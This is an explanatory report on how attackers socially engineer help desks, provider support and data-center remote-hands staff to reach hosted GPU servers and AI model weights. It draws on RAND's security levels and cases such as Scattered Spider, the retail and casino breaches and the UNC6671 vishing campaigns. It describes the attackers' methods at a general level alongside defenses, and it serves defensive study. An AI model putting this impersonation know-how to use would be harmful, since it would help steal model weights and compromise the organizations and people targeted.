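# Social engineering of provider support desks and remote-hands services

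## Support desks, remote hands and the access they hold

A hosted GPU server is a computer containing graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Its user works on it over a network and may never visit the building that houses it. Several companies share the job of keeping it running, and each has staff who can change something about it, such as who may log in, what firmware it runs, where its cables go, or whether it stays in the rack. Attackers who cannot break the software can target these staff with social engineering, which means deceiving a person about who is asking or why, so that they grant access or perform some other action.

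Several companies may have access to a server that an AI developer rents. The developer's engineers have accounts on the server and load model weights onto it. These weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The server belongs to a GPU cloud, a company that buys such servers in bulk and rents them out. The cloud's administrators can normally reach the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside the server that can control it even when its main system is off. Some clouds own their buildings, while others use colocation, which means renting space, power and cooling for their servers in someone else's data center. The landlord then controls entry to the building and usually sells remote hands, a service in which data-center technicians do physical work on a customer's equipment on request. If a part fails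 under warranty, the manufacturer may send a field engineer, who works for none of the other three companies.

The AI developer, the cloud provider, the landlord and the manufacturer each have a help desk, an in-house or contracted team that resets passwords and login devices for the company's own staff. The last three also have provider support, which handles requests from customers. Decisions at any of these seven desks can affect the same server, and the AI developer runs only one of them.

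CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, operates across 43 data centers and counts nine of the ten leading model providers as users, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so its procedures matter to most of the field. It lists data center providers, IT service providers and vendors among the third parties it deals with. It also plans to build more sites of its own, which would remove the landlord as a third party at those sites, but not the manufacturer or any outside contractors.

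Attackers have exploited distant links in such a chain before. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organization on protecting trained models from theft, gives the example of the retailer Target. The intruders first got into a heating and ventilation contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach systems that stored consumer data.

### Why support staff can get past a login

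A login page usually requires a password, and with multi-factor authentication (MFA) it also requires a second proof, such as a phone prompt or security key. People very often contact a help desk because they have forgotten the password or lost the phone. To help them, staff have the authority to set a new password or register a new device, so the account is only as safe as the identity check they make before doing so.

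Better login technology does not remove the problem. RAND notes that slightly more advanced social engineering can defeat the most common forms of MFA, so it recommends security keys, which resist fake login pages. But people lose security keys too, and a caller who persuades the desk to register a replacement can log in without having to defeat the original key.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed described a related weakness inside well-defended companies, where a few people in operations or legal departments have "break glass" access. These emergency or compliance rights can extend to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND was particularly worried about these people because their access bypasses many other defenses and some of their departments know little about technology. RAND's examples don't include support desks, but the two cases are closely alike because in both an organization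 has deliberately created a way around its own controls for times when they obstruct legitimate work.

A remote-hands technician has physical access, and can pull out a drive or move a cable without an account on the server and regardless of the operating system's permissions. The technician's authorization comes from a ticket, the recorded request that sets out what support staff or a technician should do, for whom and where. A landlord will normally accept a ticket only from an authorized contact, someone the customer has listed as allowed to order work or approve visits. The technician may know nothing about what the server is running, and so has little basis for noticing that a correctly written request makes no sense.

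### Three routes

The attacks that concern a hosted server follow three routes, and they call for different defenses.

**An attacker persuades support staff to reset a credential.** The attacker poses as an employee or customer who has lost access. Doing this by telephone or another live voice call is known as vishing, the method that made the criminal group Scattered Spider notorious. The design flaw is that the desk judges callers by information they supply themselves. The matching control is out-of-band confirmation, which means checking a request over a channel that the requester neither chose nor controls, such as by calling back a number already on file.

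**Attackers break into support systems for the files stored there.** Customers send their providers logs, screenshots and recordings of browser sessions so that staff can diagnose faults, and those files can contain secrets. In the 2023 breach of Okta, a company that sells login services, the intruder used a stolen credential to view files that customers had uploaded to recent support cases, as Bradbury (2023) reported in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*. Some of the files contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and anyone who copies a token may be able to act as that user without a password. Training staff to recognize false callers would not have prevented this breach, because it did not begin with a deceived employee. Removing secrets from the files before storing them would have left the intruder with much less.

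**An attacker persuades a technician to do a physical act.** The false request arrives as a ticket, and the technician may follow every instruction in it correctly. Two-party approval requires two separately authenticated people to agree before anyone acts, so one impostor or one hijacked account is no longer enough. After the technician leaves, the customer can look for changes using attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the hardware, firmware and software a machine is running. Attestation can only reveal changes to the parts of the machine it covers.

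An attacker can combine these routes. If a help desk wrongly resets an account that belongs to an authorized contact, the attacker's next ticket will look genuine to everyone who handles it. The documented cases come mostly from company help desks and small hosting firms. The risk to large AI clusters is inferred from these cases, because the clusters have the same kinds of desk and more valuable machines.

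### What is at stake on an AI cluster

Model weights get most of the attention because they hold the result of all the money spent on training in files that someone can copy. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put that running cost, in 2024, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centers and weights, added that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

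RAND expects the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes, to make unauthorized copying easier to notice. This helps most against copying over a network. Carrying a storage drive out of the building creates no unusual traffic, so the defense against that has to be encryption, with the keys kept somewhere other than the server.

Training data is the second asset. RAND leaves it outside the scope of its report and observes that much of it comes from public sources or commercial sellers. A customer would worry about the exceptions, such as private records, licensed collections and data from the developer's own users. Know-how is a related asset. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on the techniques behind AI progress, point out that a few lines of code or a short technical conversation can give away something valuable.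 Weights are far too large to attach to a support case, but a configuration file or an error log is small enough, which makes the second route more serious for an AI developer than the amount of data stolen would suggest.

A person who can order a shutdown or have a cable moved can interrupt a training run without copying anything, and a person who can order equipment out of a rack can steal or replace it. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more attractive as AI systems take over more of AI research, because a developer delayed at the wrong moment might then lose its lead permanently. She also warned that covert sabotage might at first show only as gradual underperformance. Her forecast concerns rival states, but ordinary extortionists already have a motive to idle a cluster.

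### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Five categories are mainly technical: running unauthorized code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it altogether, and attacks specific to AI. The other four are unusual access to data or networks, unauthorized physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. Social engineering is a single vector, filed under compromised credentials. About a third of the list concerns people or premises: social engineering, seven physical access vectors and five human intelligence vectors.

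The report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the class with the same number. RAND also drew on interviews with 32 experts to estimate how likely each class is to succeed with each vector in a single operation. The table shows the percentage ranges that RAND's 1-to-5 scores stand for.

| Security level and the attacker it should stop | Resources of that attacker, at most | Social engineering | Direct physical access | Bribes and cooperation |
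|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | 40–60% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| SL2: most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 60–80% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| SL3: crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Over 80% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
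| SL4: most standard operations by leading state-level hackers (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Over 80% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Over 80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

The percentages are for a victim with only SL1 protection, meaning an average technology company with widely available security products, so they do not predict how an SL3 company would fare against an SL3 attacker. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when many steps remain. The percentages are expert judgments, not measured rates. RAND's experts largely agreed about digital attacks, but their answers on physical access and human intelligence varied widely, so the last two columns are less certain than the first.

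Even so, the top of the table shows that an amateur with $1,000 has much better odds with social engineering, at roughly even, than of getting to the machine, at best one in five. Those odds are for a single operation. With a 50 percent chance each time, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 87.5 percent of the time. The record of Lapsus$ fits the estimate. According to RAND, this loosely organized group, which included teenagers, used targeted deception and hijacked phone numbers to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

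Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for know-how, with 44 vectors, and their experts again judged social engineering feasible for the least capable attackers. They say this is because it succeeds mainly through human and process failures on the defender's side and requires little technical skill. If they are right, a company can reduce the risk considerably by changing how its support desks work. Their list also includes "front operations and ruses" and the removal of devices and storage, neither of which is a separate vector in the 2024 report.

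Neither list has a separate entry for a technician who acts on a false ticket, and it is not obvious which column of the table would apply. The figures for physical access are low because the attacker has to get to the equipment. A remote-hands technician is already there, which moves the odds toward the social engineering column, although a landlord's strict ticket rules move them back toward the physical access figures. Verifying the customer's identity does nothing against a bribed technician, who knows the request is false. A second approver can hinder both an impostor and a corrupt insider, provided that the approver is not complicit.

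AI developers' positions on this scale are not public. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, estimated informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. RAND's SL2 threat model excludes insiders, and well-known criminal hacking groups belong to the class above it. A developer at SL2 would therefore have no particular reason to expect its defenses to stop a bribed technician or an organized gang that had learned to deceive help desks.

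## How callers get help desks to reset accounts

Much of what defenders know about attacks on help desks comes from investigations of Scattered Spider. This is security firms' name for a loose, shifting group of English-speaking criminals who steal data and demand money to keep it private. Each firm draws the group's boundaries differently and uses its own label, so the same people also appear as UNC3944, Octo Tempest or Muddled Libra. Infosecurity Magazine traces them to The Com, a wider online scene that also produced Lapsus$ and the data-theft group ShinyHunters. Some people move between these groups. Thalha Jubair, a leading member of Scattered Spider according to British police, had earlier received a youth order for offences connected to Lapsus$.

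Scattered Spider members used other methods before they relied on help desks. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2022 they sent mass text messages that led employees to fake login pages, then used the stolen passwords to get into more than 130 organizations. They also persuaded phone companies to move victims' numbers to phones they held, so they received login codes sent by text. Security keys protect against both methods, but not against a help desk wrongly resetting an account.

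### What happens over several calls

The main official account of the method is *Scattered Spider* (2025), a joint advisory from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five partner agencies in Canada, Australia and Britain. It first appeared in November 2023, and a July 2025 update added findings from FBI investigations as recent as June 2025.

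Callers begin by looking for employees with elevated access and collecting personal details about them from social media, business websites, commercial databases and leaked records. Sometimes they buy an employee's password from a criminal market. They first call to learn what steps the company's help desk requires for a password reset. In later calls to the desk and to ordinary employees, they gather the information those steps require. Once they have it, they ask an agent to reset the password or to move the employee's MFA to a device they control.

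Spreading an attack over several calls can work at many desks because each agent hears only one small request and nobody sees the whole series. A desk can fix this by logging every reset inquiry and failed identity check on the account, where the next agent will see it. The reset procedure also has to be safe even when outsiders know it, because callers can learn which questions the desk asks by making a few polite inquiries.

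An attack on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, shows that persistence matters. Jubair and Owen Flowers, both teenagers at the time, started with partial login details for TfL employees from criminal marketplaces, then tried to get the second login factor reset. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a senior officer of Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that it took them "multiple attempts" to succeed. The officer did not specify whether a person or an automated process granted the reset.

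A help desk that refuses most impostors is still vulnerable if they can try again. If it turns away 95 percent of them, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. After refusing a reset, the desk should therefore warn the real employee through contact details already on file and hold further resets on that account until someone has investigated.

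### Why a reset defeats strong login

When an employee enrolls a security key, the company's identity system stores a public code for that key with the employee's name. At each login, the key proves that it holds the matching private code, and it does this only for the genuine website, so a fake page gets nothing useful. But the cryptography proves only that the key is the enrolled one. The link between the key and a particular person depends entirely on enrollment, and help desk agents can repeat enrollment for anyone they believe is the employee.

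After a wrongful reset, the attacker logs in through the real login page with a valid password and a registered device, so every credential check passes. The system may still flag an unfamiliar device or location.

Single sign-on, in which one login opens many applications, increases the damage. The FBI and CISA describe the callers taking over accounts at companies that use it, where a single reset can open email, chat, file storage and cloud consoles. At an AI developer, the same login might also open the portal for sending tickets to a GPU cloud or a landlord, though this is an inference from how companies commonly arrange accounts.

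### What the intruders do next

The intruders first make sure they can return. According to the FBI and CISA, they register their own MFA devices and install remote management software, often the same commercial products that IT departments use. In earlier intrusions, they also connected an identity provider they controlled to the victim's single sign-on system, which let them log in as any user even after password changes. The agencies no longer list that as a current tactic, but it explains why resetting one password may not remove an intruder. The response team also has to review devices, sessions, software and new accounts.

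Next they read the company's documentation. They search shared files for stored credentials and instructions for connecting remotely, and look for backups and the consoles that manage virtual machines. They copy source code and the certificates the company uses to sign its software. In cloud accounts, they may start new machines and use them to collect data from several places. If the victim stores data in Snowflake, a cloud data platform, they often run thousands of queries at once to extract as much as possible before anyone reacts.

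In some intrusions, the group threatens to publish the data. In others, it also encrypts servers and demands payment for the key. Outside parties told the agencies that in recent cases the group may have used DragonForce ransomware on ESXi servers. Each of these servers can host many virtual machines, so encrypting one server stops everything running on it.

The intruders also search the company's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for signs that it has noticed them, and FBI and CISA report that they frequently join its incident-response calls. Joining the calls probably helps them learn how the security team is hunting them and prepare another way in. To get into the calls, they sometimes create new employee identities and support them with fake social media profiles.

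A company can guard against intruders joining its incident response calls by running the response on a separate system, with a list of participants taken from personnel records and checked by people who know them. The list can't safely come from the company directory, where the intruder may have added a name. Intruders would be harder to keep off a call about an incident on a hosted GPU cluster, because it might include staff from the developer, the cloud provider and the data center landlord who have never met.

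### The casinos and the retailers

Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts, two American casino companies, disclosed attacks in September 2023. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Caesars attributed its intrusion to social engineering of an outsourced IT support vendor and said the attackers had copied its loyalty-program database. In the same filing, Caesars described steps to have the stolen data deleted but did not mention a payment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Caesars had paid about half of a $30 million demand.

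MGM confirmed an attack but not how it began. The widely repeated story that it started with a short call to the help desk came from an online malware archive, which was relaying the attackers' own claims. The story fits the group's methods, but it is weaker evidence than the Caesars filing. The damage is much better established. Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, describes parts of Las Vegas as paralyzed for days and repeats the $100 million estimate that MGM gave investors in October 2023.

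In April 2025 attackers hit two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op. The data protection regulator, the ICO, confirmed in its *Statement on cyber incidents impacting retailers* (2025) that both companies had notified it. Ellison and Whitehouse wrote in *Incidents impacting retailers*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dated 4 May 2025, that they could not yet tell whether the attacks were linked. They treated the reports about Scattered Spider as speculation.

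That July, M&S chairman Archie Norman told a parliamentary committee about a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. Press reports linked this to Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian contractor that ran M&S's service desk. TCS had told shareholders in June that none of its systems or users had been compromised.

These two statements can both be true. An agent who follows a weak procedure can reset a customer's account for an impostor without any compromise of the contractor's own systems or accounts. M&S later gave the service-desk contract to another company, but both M&S and TCS said the tender had begun before the attack. The public record therefore supports impersonation through a third party, but it does not establish that a TCS agent performed the reset. Clorox's lawsuit against another contractor, Cognizant, depends on a similar question.

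Co-op's managers told the same committee that the attackers had impersonated an employee to get an account reset. Of the four companies, Co-op most directly confirmed the method described in the advisory.

| Victim and date | Route, and who described it | Loss, and who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Caesars, disclosed September 2023 | Deception of an IT support vendor (Caesars) | Ransom of about $15 million (press report) |
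| MGM, September 2023 | Call to the help desk (attackers' claim) | About $100 million in earnings (MGM) |
| TfL, August–September 2024 | Reset of a second login factor (NCA officer) | £29 million in loss and recovery costs (NCA), plus £10 million in lost income (TfL) |
| M&S, April 2025 | Impersonation involving a third party (M&S) | About £300 million in operating profit, before insurance and savings (M&S estimate, May 2025) |
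| Co-op, April 2025 | Impersonation of an employee (Co-op) | £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit in the first half of 2025 (Co-op) |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks, but they suggest that interruption can cost far more than a ransom. M&S stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. TfL's trains and buses kept running, but according to the National Crime Agency the attack put 148 systems out of action, and all 27,000 employees had to visit an office for a password reset. Those visits give some idea of the work needed to confirm everyone's identity again once a company can no longer trust its remote checks.

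### Arrests and sentences

Courts in Britain and the United States have since convicted several members. A London court sentenced Jubair and Flowers to five and a half years each in July 2026 for the TfL attack. Flowers had also admitted conspiring to hack two American healthcare companies.

The American convictions concern the earlier text-message campaign. Tyler Buchanan, a Scot and the last of five defendants, received six years in prison on 17 November 2026. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026) describes a conspiracy against at least a dozen companies and the theft of more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. Martin lists the other sentences as ten years for Noah Urban, 45 months each for Ahmed Elbadawy and Evans Osiebo, and two years for Joel Evans. Martin also writes that prosecutors charged the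 five over the MGM attack, but this conflicts with Buchanan's plea agreement, which covers a conspiracy that ended in April 2023, five months before the attack.

Responsibility for the retail attacks is less settled. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on M&S, Co-op and Harrods. Police did not name them, but *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) identified two of them as Flowers and Jubair. *Jail for 'Oliver Twist' hacker* (Sawyer, 2026) reports that the London court also heard that the gang had targeted M&S and Co-op. Neither man's guilty plea covered those attacks.

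More cases are pending in the United States. An indictment accuses Jubair and others of 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, affecting 47 American organizations. It alleges that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the extradition of another teenager in July 2026.

The National Crime Agency believes its action against Jubair and Flowers effectively halted Scattered Spider, and it cites Microsoft's view that the arrests seriously weakened the group. That may well be right about this group, but others can easily adopt the method. *Dialing for Data*, published on 20 November 2026 by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes other affiliates of The Com using vishing to steal cloud data from healthcare and financial companies and extort them.

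### Callers who pose as the help desk

In many of the 2026 campaigns, the attacker instead calls an employee and claims to be from IT support. This is easy to confuse with calling the help desk. During the retail attacks, the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reported a warning about criminals impersonating help desks, but the NCSC post behind it was about criminals who call help desks. Calls to employees need a different defense from calls to help desks because they deceive different people.

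Google's threat researchers have tracked one such operation, which they call UNC6671, since early 2026. According to *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026), hired callers often ring employees on their personal mobile phones, outside the company's monitoring. The callers cite a required change in login security and direct the employee to an imitation of the company's login page. As the employee types a password there, the attackers enter it on the real page. When the real page asks for a second factor, the employee supplies the code or approves the prompt, believing this is part of the change. The attackers immediately register their own MFA device.

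The employee completes the login, and the attackers add their device through the account's own security settings without involving the help desk. This puts a stranger's device on the employee's account, as a wrongful reset would, but hardening the desk alone cannot stop the attack because there is no call to check.

The attackers can then steal data quickly. In one intrusion, Larsen and colleagues found that a script had downloaded more than a million files. The extortion group also takes records from Salesforce, which companies use to manage customer relations, and from the support-ticket system Zendesk. Its ransom demands usually start in the millions of dollars and often fall to low six figures once the victim negotiates.

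The group announced in May 2026 that its BlackFile brand was closing. On 7 August, Google linked UNC6671, or operators close to it, to four more brands: Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon (Mitchell, 2026, *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift*). The evidence included shared infrastructure and identical phishing templates (Heaton, 2026, *The call that comes from your own IT desk*). Google also examined 18 Bitcoin addresses connected to the group, which held 141.65 bitcoin from payments between January and May, worth about $10.7 million at the time (Heaton, 2026). By July the callers were concentrating on private equity firms, law firms and credit rating agencies. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies*, counts more than 200 firms as targets, including Blackstone and Moody's. Some victims paid, but the targeted firms did not necessarily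 lose data.

Google's August findings also undermine two common safeguards, caller ID and emailed security alerts. The callers can make the real help desk's number appear on the employee's screen, so caller ID does not prove who is calling. PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data* quotes Google's researchers on intruders who used a hijacked mailbox to reset passwords for applications outside single sign-on, then deleted the confirmations and security alerts. An alert about a new login device should therefore go somewhere the mailbox's user cannot delete it, such as to the security team or to a phone number that was on file before the change.

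An August 2026 attack on ReliaQuest, a cybersecurity company, showed that trained staff can fall for these calls and that a second barrier can still limit the harm. Markovic (2026) reports in *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* that the company's researchers publicly warned on 17 August about a ShinyHunters campaign that included impersonating help desks. Five days later, callers phoned several ReliaQuest employees, each time using the name of a real member of the company's security team. One employee entered a password on a fake page and approved the prompt on a phone.

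By ReliaQuest's account, the attackers could then see the employee's identity dashboard but could not open any application on it, because the company allowed only devices it already trusted. The company ended the session and reset the password and every login factor. ShinyHunters posted screenshots and claimed to have gone further. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, and access to the dashboard alone would be enough to produce impressive screenshots. Device trust is useful because it does not depend on the employee's judgment. It is less certain to help after a wrongful reset, because a desk that can register a new phone may also be able to approve a new laptop. Companies should not give the same desk both powers.

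Attackers also use Microsoft Teams for the same deception. In *Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams*, Markovic (2026) reported in October that the security company Arctic Wolf had documented more than 400 incidents. In many of them, the attackers filled an employee's inbox with junk mail, then offered help minutes later from a Teams account that looked like IT support. They asked for a remote-access session, most often through Quick Assist, a support tool that comes with Windows.

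The attackers exploit a default setting in Teams, rather than a software bug, that lets outside organizations start chats with employees. Between 30 and 40 percent of the cases involved free Microsoft accounts that require no verification. A company can limit outside chats to approved partners and block remote-access tools that its own help desk does not use. A strong login method does little to stop the attack, because the employee has already logged in before giving the attacker control of the computer.

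Some impostors may also turn up in person. Google's *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against American law firms and other professional companies in early 2026. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* reports that people who may have been connected with the callers tried to enter offices as IT technicians and copy data to USB drives. Reception staff and data-center guards face the same problem as an employee on the phone. They should confirm the visit with a contact they already have, not through a number the visitor supplies.

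Heaton recommends a callback rule, a form of out-of-band confirmation that lets the help desk help stop reverse impersonation. Employees hang up on any unexpected caller from IT who asks them to log in, then call the desk on the number they already have. Heaton also advises telling staff that they will never be in trouble for hanging up. The rule works only if the desk answers promptly and can confirm whether the call was real. A company has to apply it to provider support too, since an engineer who rents GPU servers may expect calls from strangers at the cloud provider or manufacturer.

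### What the advisory recommends

The FBI and CISA begin their advisory by recommending that organizations keep and test offline backups, require phishing-resistant MFA, and control which software can run. They also recommend segmenting networks, restricting remote desktop services, watching for suspicious logins, installing updates promptly, and training employees against vishing. The agencies did not rate these measures against each form of deception, so the middle columns below are judgments based on how the attacks work.

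| Measure | Against a caller who deceives the desk | Against a caller who poses as the desk | Changes the desk's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant MFA | Weak if an agent can register a new device | Strong against fake login pages, if no weaker login method remains available | No |
| Control of remote-access and other software | Limits what the intruder can install afterward | Can block the fake technician's session | No |
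| Monitoring for suspicious logins | May reveal the new device | May reveal the attackers' session | No |
| Network segments and limits on remote desktops | Slow the spread | Slow the spread | No |
| Offline backups | Help recovery from encryption, but not from data theft | The same | No |
| Training against vishing | Helps if it includes desk agents | Helps, but one mistake is enough | Partly |

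None of the agencies' own measures sets out how a help desk should handle a reset, even though the advisory describes in detail how desks were deceived. One likely reason is that the agencies aligned their list with general security goals for all critical industries, which were not written with this attack specifically in mind. A company could adopt every measure in the advisory and still let an agent reset an administrator's account for anyone who knew a few personal facts.

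To fill this gap, the advisory only refers readers to the NCSC post, where Ellison and Whitehouse advise companies to review how the help desk authenticates employees before resetting a password, especially for accounts with elevated privileges. They do not say what check would be sufficient. They also recommend close monitoring of domain, enterprise and cloud administrator accounts in particular.

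A company that rents or colocates GPU servers should add its authorized contacts to that list. These people may have no administrator rights on any computer, so an ordinary review of privileged accounts could easily miss them. But anyone who controls their accounts can order physical work, so the help desk should handle their resets as carefully as an administrator's.

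## How well desks can verify a caller

The NCSC's advice to review identity checks does not specify which ones are good enough. Every check a desk can run over the phone establishes only that the caller knows a fact, answers a particular phone or holds a particular device. The agent infers from this that the caller is the real employee or customer.

| Check | What it establishes | What defeats it | If the caller has lost it |
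|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | The caller knows some facts about the person | Leaked records, social media, acquaintances | Many desks try an easier question |
| Employee or customer number | The caller has seen the number | Badges, old emails, earlier calls | Many desks fall back on personal questions |
| Caller ID | At best, which number the call came from | A forged or hijacked number | The caller uses another phone, so the check gives no evidence |
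| Preset caller password | The caller knows a secret agreed earlier | Theft from shared notes, an agent who accepts a near miss | Setting a new one needs some other check |
| Callback to a number on file | Someone answers that phone | A hijacked number, or a false one added earlier | A second number on file, or a manager |
| Manager approval | Someone using the manager's phone or account agrees | A hijacked account, or approval out of habit | A deputy named in advance |
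| Identity document with live video | A face appears to match a document | Forged documents, manipulated video | A visit to an office |
| Prompt to an enrolled device | Someone holding the device taps "approve" | An employee deceived into approving | A second enrolled device |
| Security key | The caller holds the enrolled key | Theft of the key and its PIN, or an earlier wrongful enrollment | A spare key |

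The last column largely determines how safe an account is, because an impostor can claim to have lost whatever the desk asks for.

### Checks on what the caller knows

Since at least 2008, researchers have doubted that personal questions are a reliable way to verify identity. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023), a study of how websites handle lost login devices, reviews the earlier experiments. In a 2009 experiment, acquaintances guessed the answers in 17 percent of attempts, and 20 percent of users forgot their own answers within six months. In a 2015 survey, 37 percent of participants had given false answers, and 40 percent could not remember their answers when they needed them. These figures come from consumer accounts. A company desk is more likely to ask about start dates, managers and office locations, which any colleague or former colleague may know.

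An employee number is also weak proof of a caller's identity, because companies print it on cards and forms for other people to read. A preset password is meant to be secret, but the caller says it aloud to an agent on each call, and anyone who can read the agent's notes may be able to reuse it. A one-time code avoids both problems if the desk's software checks it without showing it to the agent.

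Caller ID has improved in some countries, where phone companies now sign calls cryptographically. But *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying what callers claim about themselves, points out that the signature covers a phone number and its assignment, not the organization the caller claims to represent or anything that happens after the call connects. A desk can therefore treat an unexpected number as a warning, but the expected number doesn't prove who is calling.

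### Checks that reach another person or device

A callback is only as reliable as the phone number on file. An attacker could ask the desk to change that number in one call and reset a password in the next, so a desk should not rely on a new number until it has been on file for some days and the desk has warned the owner at the old one.

Even a callback to an old number depends on the phone company's support desk. The company can move a number to a new SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to the network, and whoever holds the new card then receives the callbacks. To test how easily an impostor could arrange this, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers and asked the carriers to move the numbers (*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, 2020). PhoneArena reported that all ten attempts succeeded at each of AT&T, T-Mobile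 and Verizon.

Lee and colleagues found that all five carriers used checks an attacker could easily defeat, and that attackers generally needed to pass only the weakest check because they could bypass the others. One weak check relied on recent calls on the account, which an outsider can influence by getting the customer to dial a number. T-Mobile stopped using call logs after reviewing the research, according to Fierce Wireless' *Researchers identify 5 prepaid carriers as vulnerable to SIM swap fraud*. Techdirt's *Study Shows The Internet Is Hugely Vulnerable To SIM Hijacking Attacks* reported that the other four had not fixed their problems when the study appeared.

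The experiment, done in mid-2019, involved prepaid phone customers, about whom a carrier may know very little. A data-center landlord has a contract with each customer and a list of authorized contacts, so its desk might do much better than ten failures out of ten. But any desk can make the mistake of offering an easier question to a caller who has failed a harder one.

Manager approval brings in someone who may know the employee and can ask about the request. The approver must be a different person from the requester. At two business services that Amft and colleagues tested, the support team asked the account's owner to approve the reset. The owner and the requester were the same user with the same mailbox, so the researchers approved their own request. A second approval also adds almost nothing if the manager approves only because the desk asked. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper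 on fraud that uses generative AI, recommends that two approvers each verify the request separately, since deceiving two people at once takes more work.

Identity documents work best when the organization has something to compare them with. A website that knows only a name and an email address cannot tell from a passport whether its holder owns the account, but an employer can compare the face on a video call with a photograph it took when the person was hired. Amft and colleagues note that attackers have circumvented video identification, and that some countries, including the United States and Switzerland, do not require citizens to have a government ID. Someone whose bag was stolen may have lost the document along with the phone.

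A prompt on an enrolled phone is convenient, but the employees in the BlackFile attacks approved genuine prompts while talking to an impostor. The prompt should therefore state exactly what it authorizes, such as registering a new device.

A security key gives the strongest evidence in the table if the caller uses it to sign in to the desk's own verification page. This is enough to verify someone who has only forgotten a password. Someone who has lost the key can use a second one, if it was enrolled in advance and kept elsewhere.

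### What happened when researchers asked for resets

Amft and colleagues first read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered MFA. Contacting support was the most common recovery method, at 38 percent of the sites, and a quarter published no recovery information. The researchers then created accounts on 71 sites, turned on MFA, waited a week and reported the second factor as lost. They also pretended to have lost any backup codes, but kept control of the registered email account.

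The researchers got back into 37 of the 71 accounts, or 52 percent. Thirty stayed closed, and four providers never replied. Access to the mailbox was enough in 26 of the 37. Four sites restored access immediately without asking anything, and nine let the researchers back in after warning that they would not. Thirteen accounts stayed closed because the researchers declined to send identifying documents.

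Because the researchers owned these accounts, the 52 percent figure is closer to the success rate of someone who has already taken over the user's mailbox than to that of a stranger. It is relevant to a GPU cloud whose desk trusts any request from a registered email address, because an intruder who has hijacked an engineer's single sign-on account probably has the mailbox too. The study covered free accounts and excluded services that required an existing contract, so it can't show how common it is for GPU clouds to trust email in this way.

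Domain registrars, which manage the internet names used to reach websites and email servers, are a closer comparison. Their customers are often businesses, and a wrongful reset can do serious damage. *Domijn* (van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) examined ten registrars and resellers popular for Dutch domain names. At seven of them, a customer who lost the app that generates login codes had to contact support.

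Only four support desks could be tested by telephone, one of which served two of the companies. The researchers called about their own accounts, giving only the domain, the account holder's name and the registered email address. They said that a password-reset email had not arrived and tried to get access another way. None of the desks gave it to them:

- One asked for a customer number and, when the caller did not have it, for a copy of an identity card.
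- Another asked for a copy of an identity card with everything except the name blacked out.
- A third would do nothing without a customer number.
- The fourth told the caller to ring again from the phone number on file.

These results are better than those of a 2017 study, which found that callers could arrange a lot by phone, but the evidence is still limited. If desks of this kind gave in half the time, four in a row would still refuse in one trial out of 16. The researchers also weren't trying to be as persuasive as possible, and they stopped before sending any documents. A copy of a card showing only a name would be easy to forge. Asking someone to ring back from a known number is also weaker than calling that number, because the desk is again relying on caller ID.

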